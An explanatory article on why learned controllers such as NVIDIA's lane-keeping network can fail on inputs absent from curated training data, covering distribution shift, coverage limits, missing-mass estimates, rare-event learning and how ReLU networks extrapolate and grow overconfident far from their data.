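# How learned systems behave on inputs unseen in training, and the limits of curated training data

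## Learned controllers, training data and unseen inputs

A learned controller chooses actions from sensor readings or other inputs by a rule fitted to data, whereas older controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Examples include cars that steer from camera images, and many robots and software agents. Engineers call the fitted rule a policy. No collection of examples contains every condition that arises in use, and a policy's performance on inputs that resemble its examples does not establish how it will behave on inputs that do not. Its builders usually cannot determine this by inspecting the policy, because a neural network's rule consists of a very large number of numerical weights.

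Evidence on this subject comes from mathematics, experiments that test systems on conditions withheld from training, studies of people who supervise models, the public record of driverless vehicles, trials of alarms and fallback systems, and the methods of safety assurance. These sources differ in what they can establish. A theorem is exact but often applies to an idealised network, while an accident report describes a real vehicle on a single day.

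### Building a lane-keeping controller

A controller that keeps a car in its lane is a useful running example because its task is narrow and its makers have described it in detail. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at the chip maker NVIDIA built one. Three cameras behind the windshield recorded the road while a person drove, and the car's internal data network supplied the steering angle at each moment. By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey. The recordings included day and night driving in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather.

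The team then labelled this material by road type, weather and what the driver was doing, and kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. They sampled the remaining video at ten frames a second, since a higher rate would mostly have added near-duplicates. At that rate, 72 hours would give at most 2.6 million frames. To counter a bias towards driving straight, they raised the proportion of frames that show curves. A curated training set is a set of examples that people have chosen, filtered, labelled and balanced like this.

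People seldom let a car drift far out of its lane, so recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples of how to recover. The team made additional training examples by shifting and rotating real images to imitate a car out of position, and paired each one with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

Fitting comes next. Each example is a pair: an image $x$ and a desired steering command $y$, which the team expressed as one divided by the turning radius, so that driving straight corresponds to zero. The network, with about 250,000 adjustable weights $\theta$, computes a command $f_\theta(x)$. A training algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce the average squared difference between the two:

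$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

The formula contains no term for lanes, kerbs, other cars or images outside the training set. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the network converts each new image from a single centre camera into a steering command. On a typical drive from the team's office to a nearby town, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns.

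### What a test score measures

To judge a policy, engineers hold back some examples during training and measure the policy's error on them. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) states the assumption behind this method, which is that the training examples, test examples and deployment inputs all come from the same distribution. The training distribution is how often different inputs occur in the process that produced the training data. If the assumption holds, the average error on the held-out examples is a fair estimate of the average error in use, and more test examples make the estimate more precise.

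Suppose the lane keeper gives an acceptable command on 99% of 10,000 held-out frames. If the frames were independent draws (neighbouring video frames are not), the true rate would very probably lie within about 0.2 percentage points of that figure. That would be a precise estimate of the average, but it would not show which kinds of frame the controller fails on. If tunnels make up 1% of the frames, a controller that fails on every tunnel frame and no others will score 99%, but the same controller will score 80% on a route that is one-fifth tunnel. Inputs that never occur under the training distribution have no effect on the score, so two policies with identical scores can behave quite differently on them.

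A plain average also counts every error equally. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, contrast this with safety engineering, which usually measures risk by multiplying how often a situation occurs by how severe its consequences are. Percentages can also make performance look better than it is. In its simulator, the NVIDIA team counted each human takeover as six seconds of lost autonomy, so 98% autonomy means a takeover every five minutes, and 99% means one every ten.

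A control policy can score best on recorded examples and still perform worst when it acts. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, compared three steering policies at comma.ai, a company that develops driver-assistance software. One policy only copied recorded human driving, while the other two practised in simulators made from such recordings. On 1,500 held-out segments, the copying policy had the lowest average error, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. When each policy steered in a separate driving simulator, the copying policy settled into a proper lane position in 5 of 24 tests, while the other two did so in all 24. A steering error changes the next image, so the car soon meets conditions unlike those in the held-out segments. The sample of 24 simulated tests is small, but a difference of 19 is unlikely to be due to chance.

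A test can hide a fault when its data come from the same distribution as the training data. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from mid-2019. The lane keeper's scores kept rising in a simulator that warped real recordings to imitate new camera positions, while its driving on real roads became less stable. The networks were using traces that the warping left in the images. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning one that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no causal link to it. The training images contained the same traces as the simulated ones, so a better score did not indicate better driving.

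### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Here $p$ denotes the frequencies in training and $q$ those in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three standard forms of shift, which differ in what changes and what stays the same.

| Form | What changes | What stays fixed | Lane-keeping example |
|---|---|---|---|
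| Covariate shift (the inputs) | $q(x) \neq p(x)$ | $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ | A controller trained by day steers at night. The images are darker, but the right command for any given image is the same. |
| Prior probability shift, or label shift (the outcome frequencies) | $q(y) \neq p(y)$ | $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$ | A controller trained mostly on straight stretches moves to a winding road nearby. Sharp commands become common, though a bend of given sharpness looks as it did. |
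| Concept shift (the relation between them) | $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ | $q(x) = p(x)$ | A country moves its traffic from the right side of the road to the left overnight. The roads look the same and the old commands are wrong. |

The vocabulary is not quite settled. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate label shift with a class that was absent from training, which is a larger change than a new mix of the old classes. Their list of causes is useful because several can occur without the system moving somewhere unfamiliar, such as a camera that has begun to blur, a mounting that vibrates more with age, or rain heavier than the designers expected.

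Real changes usually involve more than one type of shift in the table. Snow changes the images, and it may also change the right path, since drivers follow ruts where they can no longer see the lines. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow an assumption for common tasks. In pure concept shift, the inputs look entirely ordinary, so a monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect it.

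If a controller trained on daytime driving scores worse at night than by day, part of the drop may come from night driving being harder for any controller. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, recommends comparing that controller with one trained on night driving, using the same night test for both. The difference between their scores is the part of the drop due to the shift.

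### Three ways of being unseen

Nearly every frame of a new drive differs pixel by pixel from the training frames, but most cause no trouble. The term "out-of-distribution input" covers only inputs that are impossible or very improbable under the training distribution. To apply it, people need to describe the scene by factors such as light, weather and road type. In these terms, an input can be unfamiliar in three ways.

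An unseen input may have a value beyond the recorded range. In an early trial by Bojarski and colleagues, a small wheeled robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. Its training images included sideways shifts but none in which the robot pointed at an angle to the path. The team added rotated images with matching corrections, and the robot then stayed on the path.

An unseen input may be a new combination of familiar factors. A training set can contain fog, night and unpaved roads without containing an unpaved road on a foggy night. This kind of gap is easy to overlook because checking for each factor separately won't reveal it.

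An input may also contain a new kind of object that the description doesn't include. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which arrived unexpectedly and are missing from many detection datasets. A detector trained on those datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, which is reasonable given the rider's shape but misleading about how fast the rider can move.

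### The operating domain and the data

The operating domain is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, in which a system's makers say people may use it. Engineers often call it the "operational design domain", the term in the standard of the Society of Automotive Engineers. The makers' description of this domain need not match the training distribution, which depends on how the data was produced.

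An input can be inside the domain but missing from the training data. Hodge and colleagues point out that for a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, even if too few training images include that sign for the network to learn it. Training data can also include conditions outside the domain. The NVIDIA recordings included snow and unpaved roads, but if a manufacturer sold the resulting controller only for dry highways, those conditions would be outside the domain.

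A car may confirm from its position, clock and rain sensor that it is operating within its intended domain, and still receive an image unlike anything in training. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore treats "in the domain" and "in distribution" as two separate requirements on an input. Defining the domain more precisely will only partly close the gap between them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot write a full specification, and that boundaries drawn for the whole system do not always match the boundaries relevant to the network.

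### Curation and coverage

Coverage is the share of conditions encountered in use that the training data represent. Work on aviation systems, following objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, divides coverage into completeness and representativeness. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative if they follow the frequencies that the domain prescribes. These goals conflict in a set of limited size. A set with one example of every combination would be complete but very unrepresentative, while a random sample would leave out most of the rare combinations. The extra curves in the NVIDIA set made it less representative by design and introduced what the table above calls a label shift between the road and the training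 set.

The chance that a random sample misses a condition depends on how often the condition occurs and how large the sample is. In a curated dataset, people choose what to include, so the gaps depend instead on those people's limitations.

Some gaps in training data exist because the curators didn't anticipate an input, such as scooters before they were invented. Others exist because, as Hodge and colleagues note, some data are too expensive or too dangerous to obtain. Some gaps are also deliberate, since relevance, one of their four criteria for good training data, calls for excluding out-of-distribution material.

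The remaining gaps in the data depend on which properties people could label. Bojarski and colleagues (2020) describe how labellers at NVIDIA tagged each clip by manoeuvre, road type and road condition, such as dry or wet. Curators can count and balance only tagged properties. Labellers checked one another's work, and the team also ran an already trained network over the new clips. Where its output differed greatly from the labels, the most experienced labellers reviewed the clip. This caught real mistakes, and the team found that a few mislabelled segments could cause unexpected failures. But a correct label on a very unusual scene can produce the same disagreement as a wrong label on an ordinary one, and a person's judgement then determines what the network learns. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats training data as the specification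 of a learned component and says that this specification is always incomplete.

At the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, small changes in lighting and surroundings were enough to make NVIDIA's demonstration car drive worse. The team had tuned the car with recordings from the demonstration course, including its paved, gravel and grass surfaces and some movable obstacles. They set up during an unusual rainy spell, and the car drove worse when the sun came out. When the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track before the opening, it failed to stay in its lanes. The team quickly retrained the network on site with the new lighting and objects, and the car drove well throughout the event. They could do this because the car drove only on one closed course and they were there to watch it.

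## Why a finite training set cannot cover every condition

### Counting combinations

Suppose engineers describe each driving scene by twelve factors, such as weather, light, road surface and traffic density, and give each factor five levels. There are $5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625$ possible combinations. Even if each of the NVIDIA lane keeper's frames (at most 2.6 million) had shown a different combination, they would have covered only about 1% of the total. Driving for one minute in each combination would take about 464 years without a break.

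Every added factor multiplies the count, so a thirteenth would raise it to 1.2 billion. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, classify scenarios by yes-or-no features, and $n$ features give up to $2^n$ classes. In their example, a car waits to turn left at a T-junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. Three features (whether the car turns, whether there is oncoming traffic, and whether there is a pedestrian) give eight classes, and this recording covers one of them, or 12.5%. The true number of classes is often smaller than $2^n$ because some features depend on others. For instance, a car can't overtake on a single-lane road.

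The count also depends on how finely people divide the conditions. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors that two people wore during 14 activities. When they also divided the recordings by the tilt of the sensor, the 14 types became 44, and dividing them again by intensity of movement gave 78, which left fewer examples of each type. A claim of full coverage therefore holds only for a particular list of types. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports that coverage of over 200,000 scenarios from motorway recordings could reach 100% under certain conditions, but it leaves to future research whether the recordings themselves are complete.

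Counting combinations gives the same weight to a dry road at noon and a hailstorm at a tunnel entrance. A training set with 1% of the combinations could still cover 99% of actual driving if the rest almost never occur. To find out whether it does, engineers need to estimate how often a car will encounter conditions missing from the data.

### Estimating the chance of something new

The long tail consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Its total probability is hard to estimate because the missing types leave no trace in the data. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a method during their wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. If $n$ clips contain $f_1$ types that occur exactly once, the chance that the next clip is of a type not yet seen is about

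$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If a set of $n$ clips is shuffled, each clip is equally likely to come last. The last clip shows a new type only if no other clip shares that type, so the chance that it does is $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of types that occur exactly once in the set. The next clip collected has almost the same chance of showing a new type. If 100,000 clips contain 2,000 types that occur once, about 2% of further clips will show something new.

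Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give the exact expected probability of the unseen types after $n$ independent draws, where type $s$ has probability $p_s$:

$$\mathbf{E}[U_n] = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^n$$

Each term multiplies the chance that a type comes next by the chance that it appeared in none of the $n$ draws. The expected value of $f_1/n$ is the same sum with $n-1$ in place of $n$, so the estimate is too high on average, by less than $1/n$.

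*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's expected squared error is at most about $0.62/n$, whatever the distribution. With 100,000 clips, the typical error is at most 0.25 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish 2% from 1%, but not one in ten thousand from one in a million, and safety often depends on rates that small. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can keep the relative error small for every distribution, however much data it has.

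The estimate also assumes that the clips are independent and that each condition appears in them as often as it does in use. If one drive through a hailstorm yields twenty clips, hail is counted as occurring twenty times instead of once, and the estimate comes out too low. Counting drives instead of clips reduces this problem.

The shape of the tail determines how quickly more data shrinks the unseen share. The table applies Berend and Kontorovich's formula to three distributions, each with an unseen share of 2% at 100,000 clips. Two of them are power laws, in which the probability of the $i$-th most common type is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ and the unseen share falls roughly as $n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail.

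| Distribution of types | Unseen share at 200,000 clips | Unseen share at 1 million clips | Clips needed to reach 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,600 equally common types | 0.04% | practically zero | 159,000 |
| Power law, $\beta = 2$ | 1.4% | 0.6% | 10 million |
| Power law, $\beta = 1.25$ | 1.7% | 1.3% | 10 billion |

If all types are equally common, about 60% more data removes nine-tenths of the gap, but if their frequencies follow the heavier power law, the same improvement takes 100,000 times as much data.

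A single example may also be too few to learn from, so Pal and colleagues estimate the total probability of types that have fewer than a chosen number of examples. When they divided their motion data finely, about 95% of the probability belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Both samples are small, and coarser types would have given lower figures, so the 95% should not be taken as typical of machine learning in general.

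### Heavy tails on the road

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) applies this reasoning to road testing. He imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles and fix each problem they find.

Suppose a self-driving car meets a surprise once every 1 million miles on average, and its developers test it for 1 billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the developers will meet each kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the test will reveal only about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The rate of surprises before the test is the same in both cases, so developers cannot predict from that rate alone how much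 testing will help.

Koopman chose these numbers for illustration, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. His conclusion therefore depends on the tail being that heavy. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues more firmly that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many unusual cases to catch them all. He adds that safety depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and never required catching every case.

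### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Rare events are hard to learn from even when the recordings contain them. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a comment article in *Nature Communications*, that safety-critical events are so infrequent that the learning signal from them is lost among ordinary data. They consider this rarity, rather than the shape of the distribution's tail, the essential problem.

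Their argument concerns the gradient, which is the direction in which a training algorithm changes the network's weights. The algorithm computes a gradient for each example in a batch and takes the average. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the examples is safety-critical, and the gradients of the ordinary examples cancel out on average because the network already handles them. Each ordinary example still pushes the weights slightly one way or another. Setting those pushes to zero would leave the expected gradient unchanged and reduce its variance:

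$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all examples}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical examples only})$$

If one example in a million is critical, including the ordinary examples makes the variance at least a million times larger. Only about one in 1,000 random batches of 1,000 examples would contain a critical one. The problem also gets worse as a car becomes safer, because it produces fewer critical events to learn from.

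The factor of $1/\rho$ also assumes that the size of an example's gradient is unrelated to whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng expect this to hold roughly at the start of training, when the weights are random. But at that stage a policy that copies drivers has not yet learned ordinary driving, so the gradients from ordinary examples do not cancel out, as the other assumption requires. Because the two assumptions fit different stages of training, the factor is better read for such a policy as an indication of scale than as an exact bound. Liu and Feng say that the effect can appear even if neither assumption holds strictly.

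One remedy would be to train only on critical events, but engineers would first have to identify them. In an earlier version under the same title, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that crashes alone are not enough. The network also needs near misses, and much of the recording before a crash may be ordinary driving. Existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one, but Liu and Feng estimate that the ratio in safety-critical driving tasks is often more than a million to one.

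In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, reach a similar conclusion with a small mathematical model. In their model, 90% of the examples are of one common kind that has two equally correct answers, as when a driver could safely pass an obstacle on either side. Each recording shows only one of the answers, so these examples push the weights back and forth at random. After $T$ training steps, the signal from a rare case with probability $p$ has grown in proportion to $pT$, and the noise from the common examples in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The signal stands out only once $T$ is of the order of $1/p^2$, so a case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training.

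When the rare cases follow a power law with $\beta = 2$, the error in this model falls as $T^{-1/4}$. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps, whereas the unseen share in the table above falls tenfold with 100 times as many clips. In this model, learning the rare cases takes far more data than encountering them. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow the right answers for the rare cases to be arbitrary, so knowing some of them does not help with the others, and real driving has more structure than that. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it promotes its own alternative to simply collecting more data.

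### What filtering and balancing add to the gaps

If curators raise the share of critical clips in the training data from one in a million to one in ten, nearly every batch will contain some. This helps only with conditions that the recordings already include. If one clip is repeated a thousand times, the network may also fit its incidental details, such as a particular tree or shadow, instead of the feature that made the scene dangerous.

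Filtering tends to remove the rarest types first, because a type with one example is hard to label reliably and can look like an error. Suppose curators discard the 2,000 types that occurred once in the 100,000 clips. No remaining type occurs only once, so the Good-Turing estimate drops from 2% to zero. But the chance that a car meets a type absent from its training set has risen above 2%, because the discarded types are now absent too. The estimate is meaningful only for the raw recordings, before anyone filters or balances them.

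The choice of where and when to record can also leave out conditions that are common in use. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The developers had apparently not trained it on scenes with rain or construction sites, where people often wear yellow. Such a gap can occur without a heavy tail, and more recordings of the same kind would not have closed this one.

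### Generalising across combinations

Often, most of the 244 million combinations do not need their own examples in the training set. Suppose the right speed equals a base value plus a separate adjustment for each of the twelve factors. Each factor then needs four adjustments relative to its first level, so $1 + 12 \times 4 = 49$ numbers determine the speed for all 244 million combinations. Allowing every pair of factors to interact adds 1,056 numbers, for a total of 1,105. A modest data set could determine all of them if it varied the factors enough.

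Neural networks have assumptions of this kind built in. Image networks usually apply the same small set of weights at every position, so they do not need separate examples of a pedestrian on the left and one on the right. Engineers can add other assumptions by hand. Pal and colleagues describe how correcting for the orientation of a worn sensor merges many types into one. Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, although these learners already have years of experience with objects and other people. Liu and Feng suggest that large models trained on broad collections of text and images could supply similar background knowledge.

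A large unseen share is harmless if the controller performs well on types of input missing from its training data. Suppose the unseen share is 2%. A controller that is right 99% of the time on both seen and unseen types has an overall accuracy of 99%. If it is right only half the time on unseen types, its overall accuracy falls to 98%, and a third of those unseen types might involve pedestrians. The Good-Turing estimate measures the size of the unseen share, not the controller's performance on it.

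Some combinations need their own examples because the right action depends on several factors together. Koopman compares two scenes that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it to "slow". Every element is common in training data, and the scenes differ in whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

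A network that has seen only one of these scenes needs some assumption about the other. The data cannot supply that assumption, as the eight scenario classes at the T-junction show. Suppose the recordings cover five of the classes, and each class has one right action, either "wait" or "go". The three missing classes leave $2^3 = 8$ different rules that agree with all the recordings. For any missing class, four of these rules prescribe waiting and four prescribe going. Averaged over the eight rules, every learning method, even a coin toss, is therefore right half the time on the missing classes. The no-free-lunch theorem is the general result that, averaged equally over all possible rules, no learning method does better than any other on cases outside its data.

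The theorem establishes that success on new combinations depends on assumptions that happen to fit the world. It does not imply that networks fail on new combinations in practice, because the possible rules are not all equally likely in the real world. Physics and traffic law exclude most of them. All eight rules fit the five recorded classes perfectly, so neither the training error nor a held-out test from those classes can distinguish between the rules. Only a recording of a missing class, or knowledge from outside the data, can distinguish between them. A test on two of the three missing classes would still leave two rules, which would disagree about the third class.

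### Generated driving scenes

Simulation can produce examples that cars have not recorded. Engineers can build a simulator by hand, but Koopman warned in his 2018 slides that it "Only tests things you have thought of!" A newer approach uses a world model, a network trained to generate how a scene looks and changes as a vehicle moves through it.

In February 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo described a world model for driving built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos (Waymo, 2026). Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light) as well as camera images. Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and an elephant on the road.

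Engineers control the model in three ways. They can specify how the car drives, which lets them replay a recorded event with a different driving decision. They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users. They can also change conditions such as the time of day or the weather by describing the change in words. The model can convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

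These controls address both problems described above. Engineers can change the weather and light in a recorded drive to produce combinations that the fleet never encountered, and they can generate a rare event as often as training requires. The general videos also add information, because they show things that Waymo's cars have not encountered. In comma.ai's comparison of steering policies, practice in simulators beat copying alone, which provides some independent support for the approach.

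However, a generator has its own training distribution. The videos contain what people chose to film, and the lidar data come from places where cars with lidar have driven. Waymo says the model can depict situations its fleet never observed directly. For those situations, the model has to infer the lidar data from what it learned about other scenes, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs moves from the controller to the generator. A generated scene could look convincing but have the wrong tyre grip on snow or lidar reflections from floodwater, and a controller trained on it would learn the error. NVIDIA's networks had already learned from traces that image warping left in their simulated views.

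Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of how closely the generated scenes match real ones, or of how much they improve its cars' driving. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but not to be sufficient. People still have to decide what to generate, and the National Academies note that it is difficult to anticipate how novelty will enter a system's domain. The most direct check of a generated scene would be to compare its lidar data with a real recording, but for the rarest events no such recording may exist.

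## What a trained network outputs far from its training data

A neural network multiplies, adds and applies simple functions to whatever numbers it receives. A lane-keeping network given a photograph of a kitchen therefore returns a steering command, unless engineers have built in a way to withhold one. The training loss has no term for such images, so it does not favour any particular command for them.

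A well-known theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network matches it as closely as desired throughout that region. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not apply outside the region. More careful fitting cannot remove this limit, because infinitely many processes agree on any finite range of training data and differ arbitrarily outside it (*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, 2026). Similarly, eight rules fitted all the T-junction recordings.

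A network's outputs far from its training data are still not random. They depend on the network's components, the features it happened to learn, and sometimes its random initial weights.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. It takes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and returns $\max(0, z)$, so it either passes the sum on unchanged or returns zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which reduces to a single weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each.

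*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that along any straight ray from the origin, a ReLU network's output eventually changes at a constant rate. The network's linear regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

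That argument does not show how soon the straight part begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, so the networks became linear almost as soon as the data ended. Xu and colleagues also proved that the slope of a two-layer network approaches its final value at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance along the ray. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but ordinary networks of various depths and widths showed the same pattern in the experiments.

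Suppose a network is trained to predict a car's braking distance at speeds up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). With a deceleration of 5 m/s², the distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/10$, or 40 metres at the top of the range. If the network continues along the tangent at that point, it predicts 80 metres at 30 m/s, where the car needs 90, and 120 metres at 40 m/s, where the car needs 160.

More examples from the same range would not correct a network's errors outside it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes small ReLU networks that learned $x^2$ between −3 and 3 from increasing numbers of points. The error inside the range fell almost tenfold, while the number of bends in the fitted line barely changed. The extra data moved the existing bends to better positions, but there were no points outside the range to produce bends there. Networks whose units level off, such as tanh units, can settle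 at a constant instead of following a sloping line.

Extrapolating in a straight line is correct when the true relation is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network converges to a linear target everywhere, provided the training examples extend in every direction from the origin. When they restricted some input variables to one sign or held one fixed, the error outside the training data was much larger.

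Engineers can sometimes make the relation linear by changing the inputs. Braking distance, for example, becomes linear if they supply $v^2$ instead of $v$. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* treats a sine wave similarly, replacing $x$ with the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ so that every input, however large, falls on the circle that the training data already cover. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) recommends combining networks with symbolic models. These methods require someone to know the form of the law in advance, which is realistic for braking but not for how a pedestrian looks in fog.

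### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, and engineers usually read the largest percentage as its confidence. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the scores:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If the scores are linear along a ray, the gap between the two classes' scores is linear too. Suppose it grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance from a point where the classes are tied. At distance 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At distance 10 the gap is 5 and the confidence is over 99%, although the input resembles the training data less.

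Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves outward along almost every ray. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, a condition they consider very weak. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves the effect farther out. With a divisor of 5, the classifier in the example reaches the same 99% confidence at distance 50.

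However, the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured the average confidence of ordinary classifiers on valid images of kinds absent from their training data. Both classifiers in the table choose among ten classes, so an uninformed guess would have 10% confidence.

| Test images | Trained on handwritten digits | Trained on photographs of ten kinds of object |
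|---|---|---|
| New images of the training kind | 99% | 95% |
| Handwritten letters | 82% | not tested |
| Photographs of other kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | not tested | 76% |
| House numbers | not tested | 80% |
| Smoothed random noise | 46% | 83% |
| The same noise, altered to raise confidence | 100% | 100% |

Confidence fell on unfamiliar images but stayed high enough that a low-confidence alarm, or a person reading the value on a display, would miss many of them.

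Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training set and trained the networks to give low confidence on them, even when the images had been slightly altered to raise it. For the classifier of photographs, average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26% on house numbers, and accuracy on the original task did not drop. Average confidence stayed at 76% on the other photographs. The extra training had lowered confidence on images quite unlike the original ones, but not on similar-looking images from other classes.

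The rise in confidence comes from the network's architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which add up bump-shaped functions centred on training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and the confidence approaches that of an uninformed guess.

### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a pattern that seems to contradict the theorem. As images or texts became less like the training data, the outputs of many networks moved towards a constant value, close to the best guess possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training data, so confidence falls as inputs become less familiar. For a network trained on squared error, like the lane keeper, it is the average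 of the training outputs. If left and right bends balance out, the average command is to steer nearly straight.

The experiments used eight datasets, with changes such as sketches in place of photographs, added blur, and skin images from another country. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training set. The network's outputs were closer to the constant when the two sets were easier to tell apart. The evidence from product reviews is weaker because they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, and its outputs on misclassified inputs may well be closer to the constant anyway.

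Kang and colleagues explain a network's output on unfamiliar inputs by the size of the signal inside the network. After training, each layer responds strongly to a few combinations of features that were common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs mostly produce other combinations, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Each layer also adds fixed numbers, called biases, that do not depend on the input. When the signal is weak, the biases determine the output. In the trained networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the combined effect of the biases was close to the best constant guess.

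This suggests how both findings can be true of the same network. Multiplying an input by a large number strengthens the signal relative to the biases, and the output follows a straight line. Changing an image's content while keeping its brightness in the normal range often weakens the signal, and the output drifts towards the constant. The first case matters more for quantities with no fixed upper limit, such as speed or distance, and the second for camera images. This is only a rule of thumb, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet state exactly when the drift occurs.

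They also report two exceptions. Images that an attacker has altered to mislead a network produce a stronger signal than normal images and move the output away from the constant. Speckled noise had the same effect in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. The network's estimates rose with the noise, possibly because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

A network whose output drifts towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs is safe only if that constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. One network predicted the points for each option. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class without looking at the image scores an average of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so abstaining is the better choice. As the images became noisier, this network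 abstained more often. A standard classifier, trained only to name the class, never abstained. A lane keeper's constant output is to drive nearly straight, which is wrong in a bend.

### Shortcuts

When a network relies on a shortcut, an input's distance from the training data is a poor guide to how the network will behave. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so ink was good evidence of cancer. In use, the classifier would help make that judgement before any ink was drawn, so it could receive photographs that otherwise looked like the training images but lacked the feature its output depended on.

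More data of the same kind would not have helped. The doctors' ink marks may have reflected things they knew that the photographs did not show. If so, a classifier that used the ink would have scored better than one that ignored it, both in training and on held-out images.

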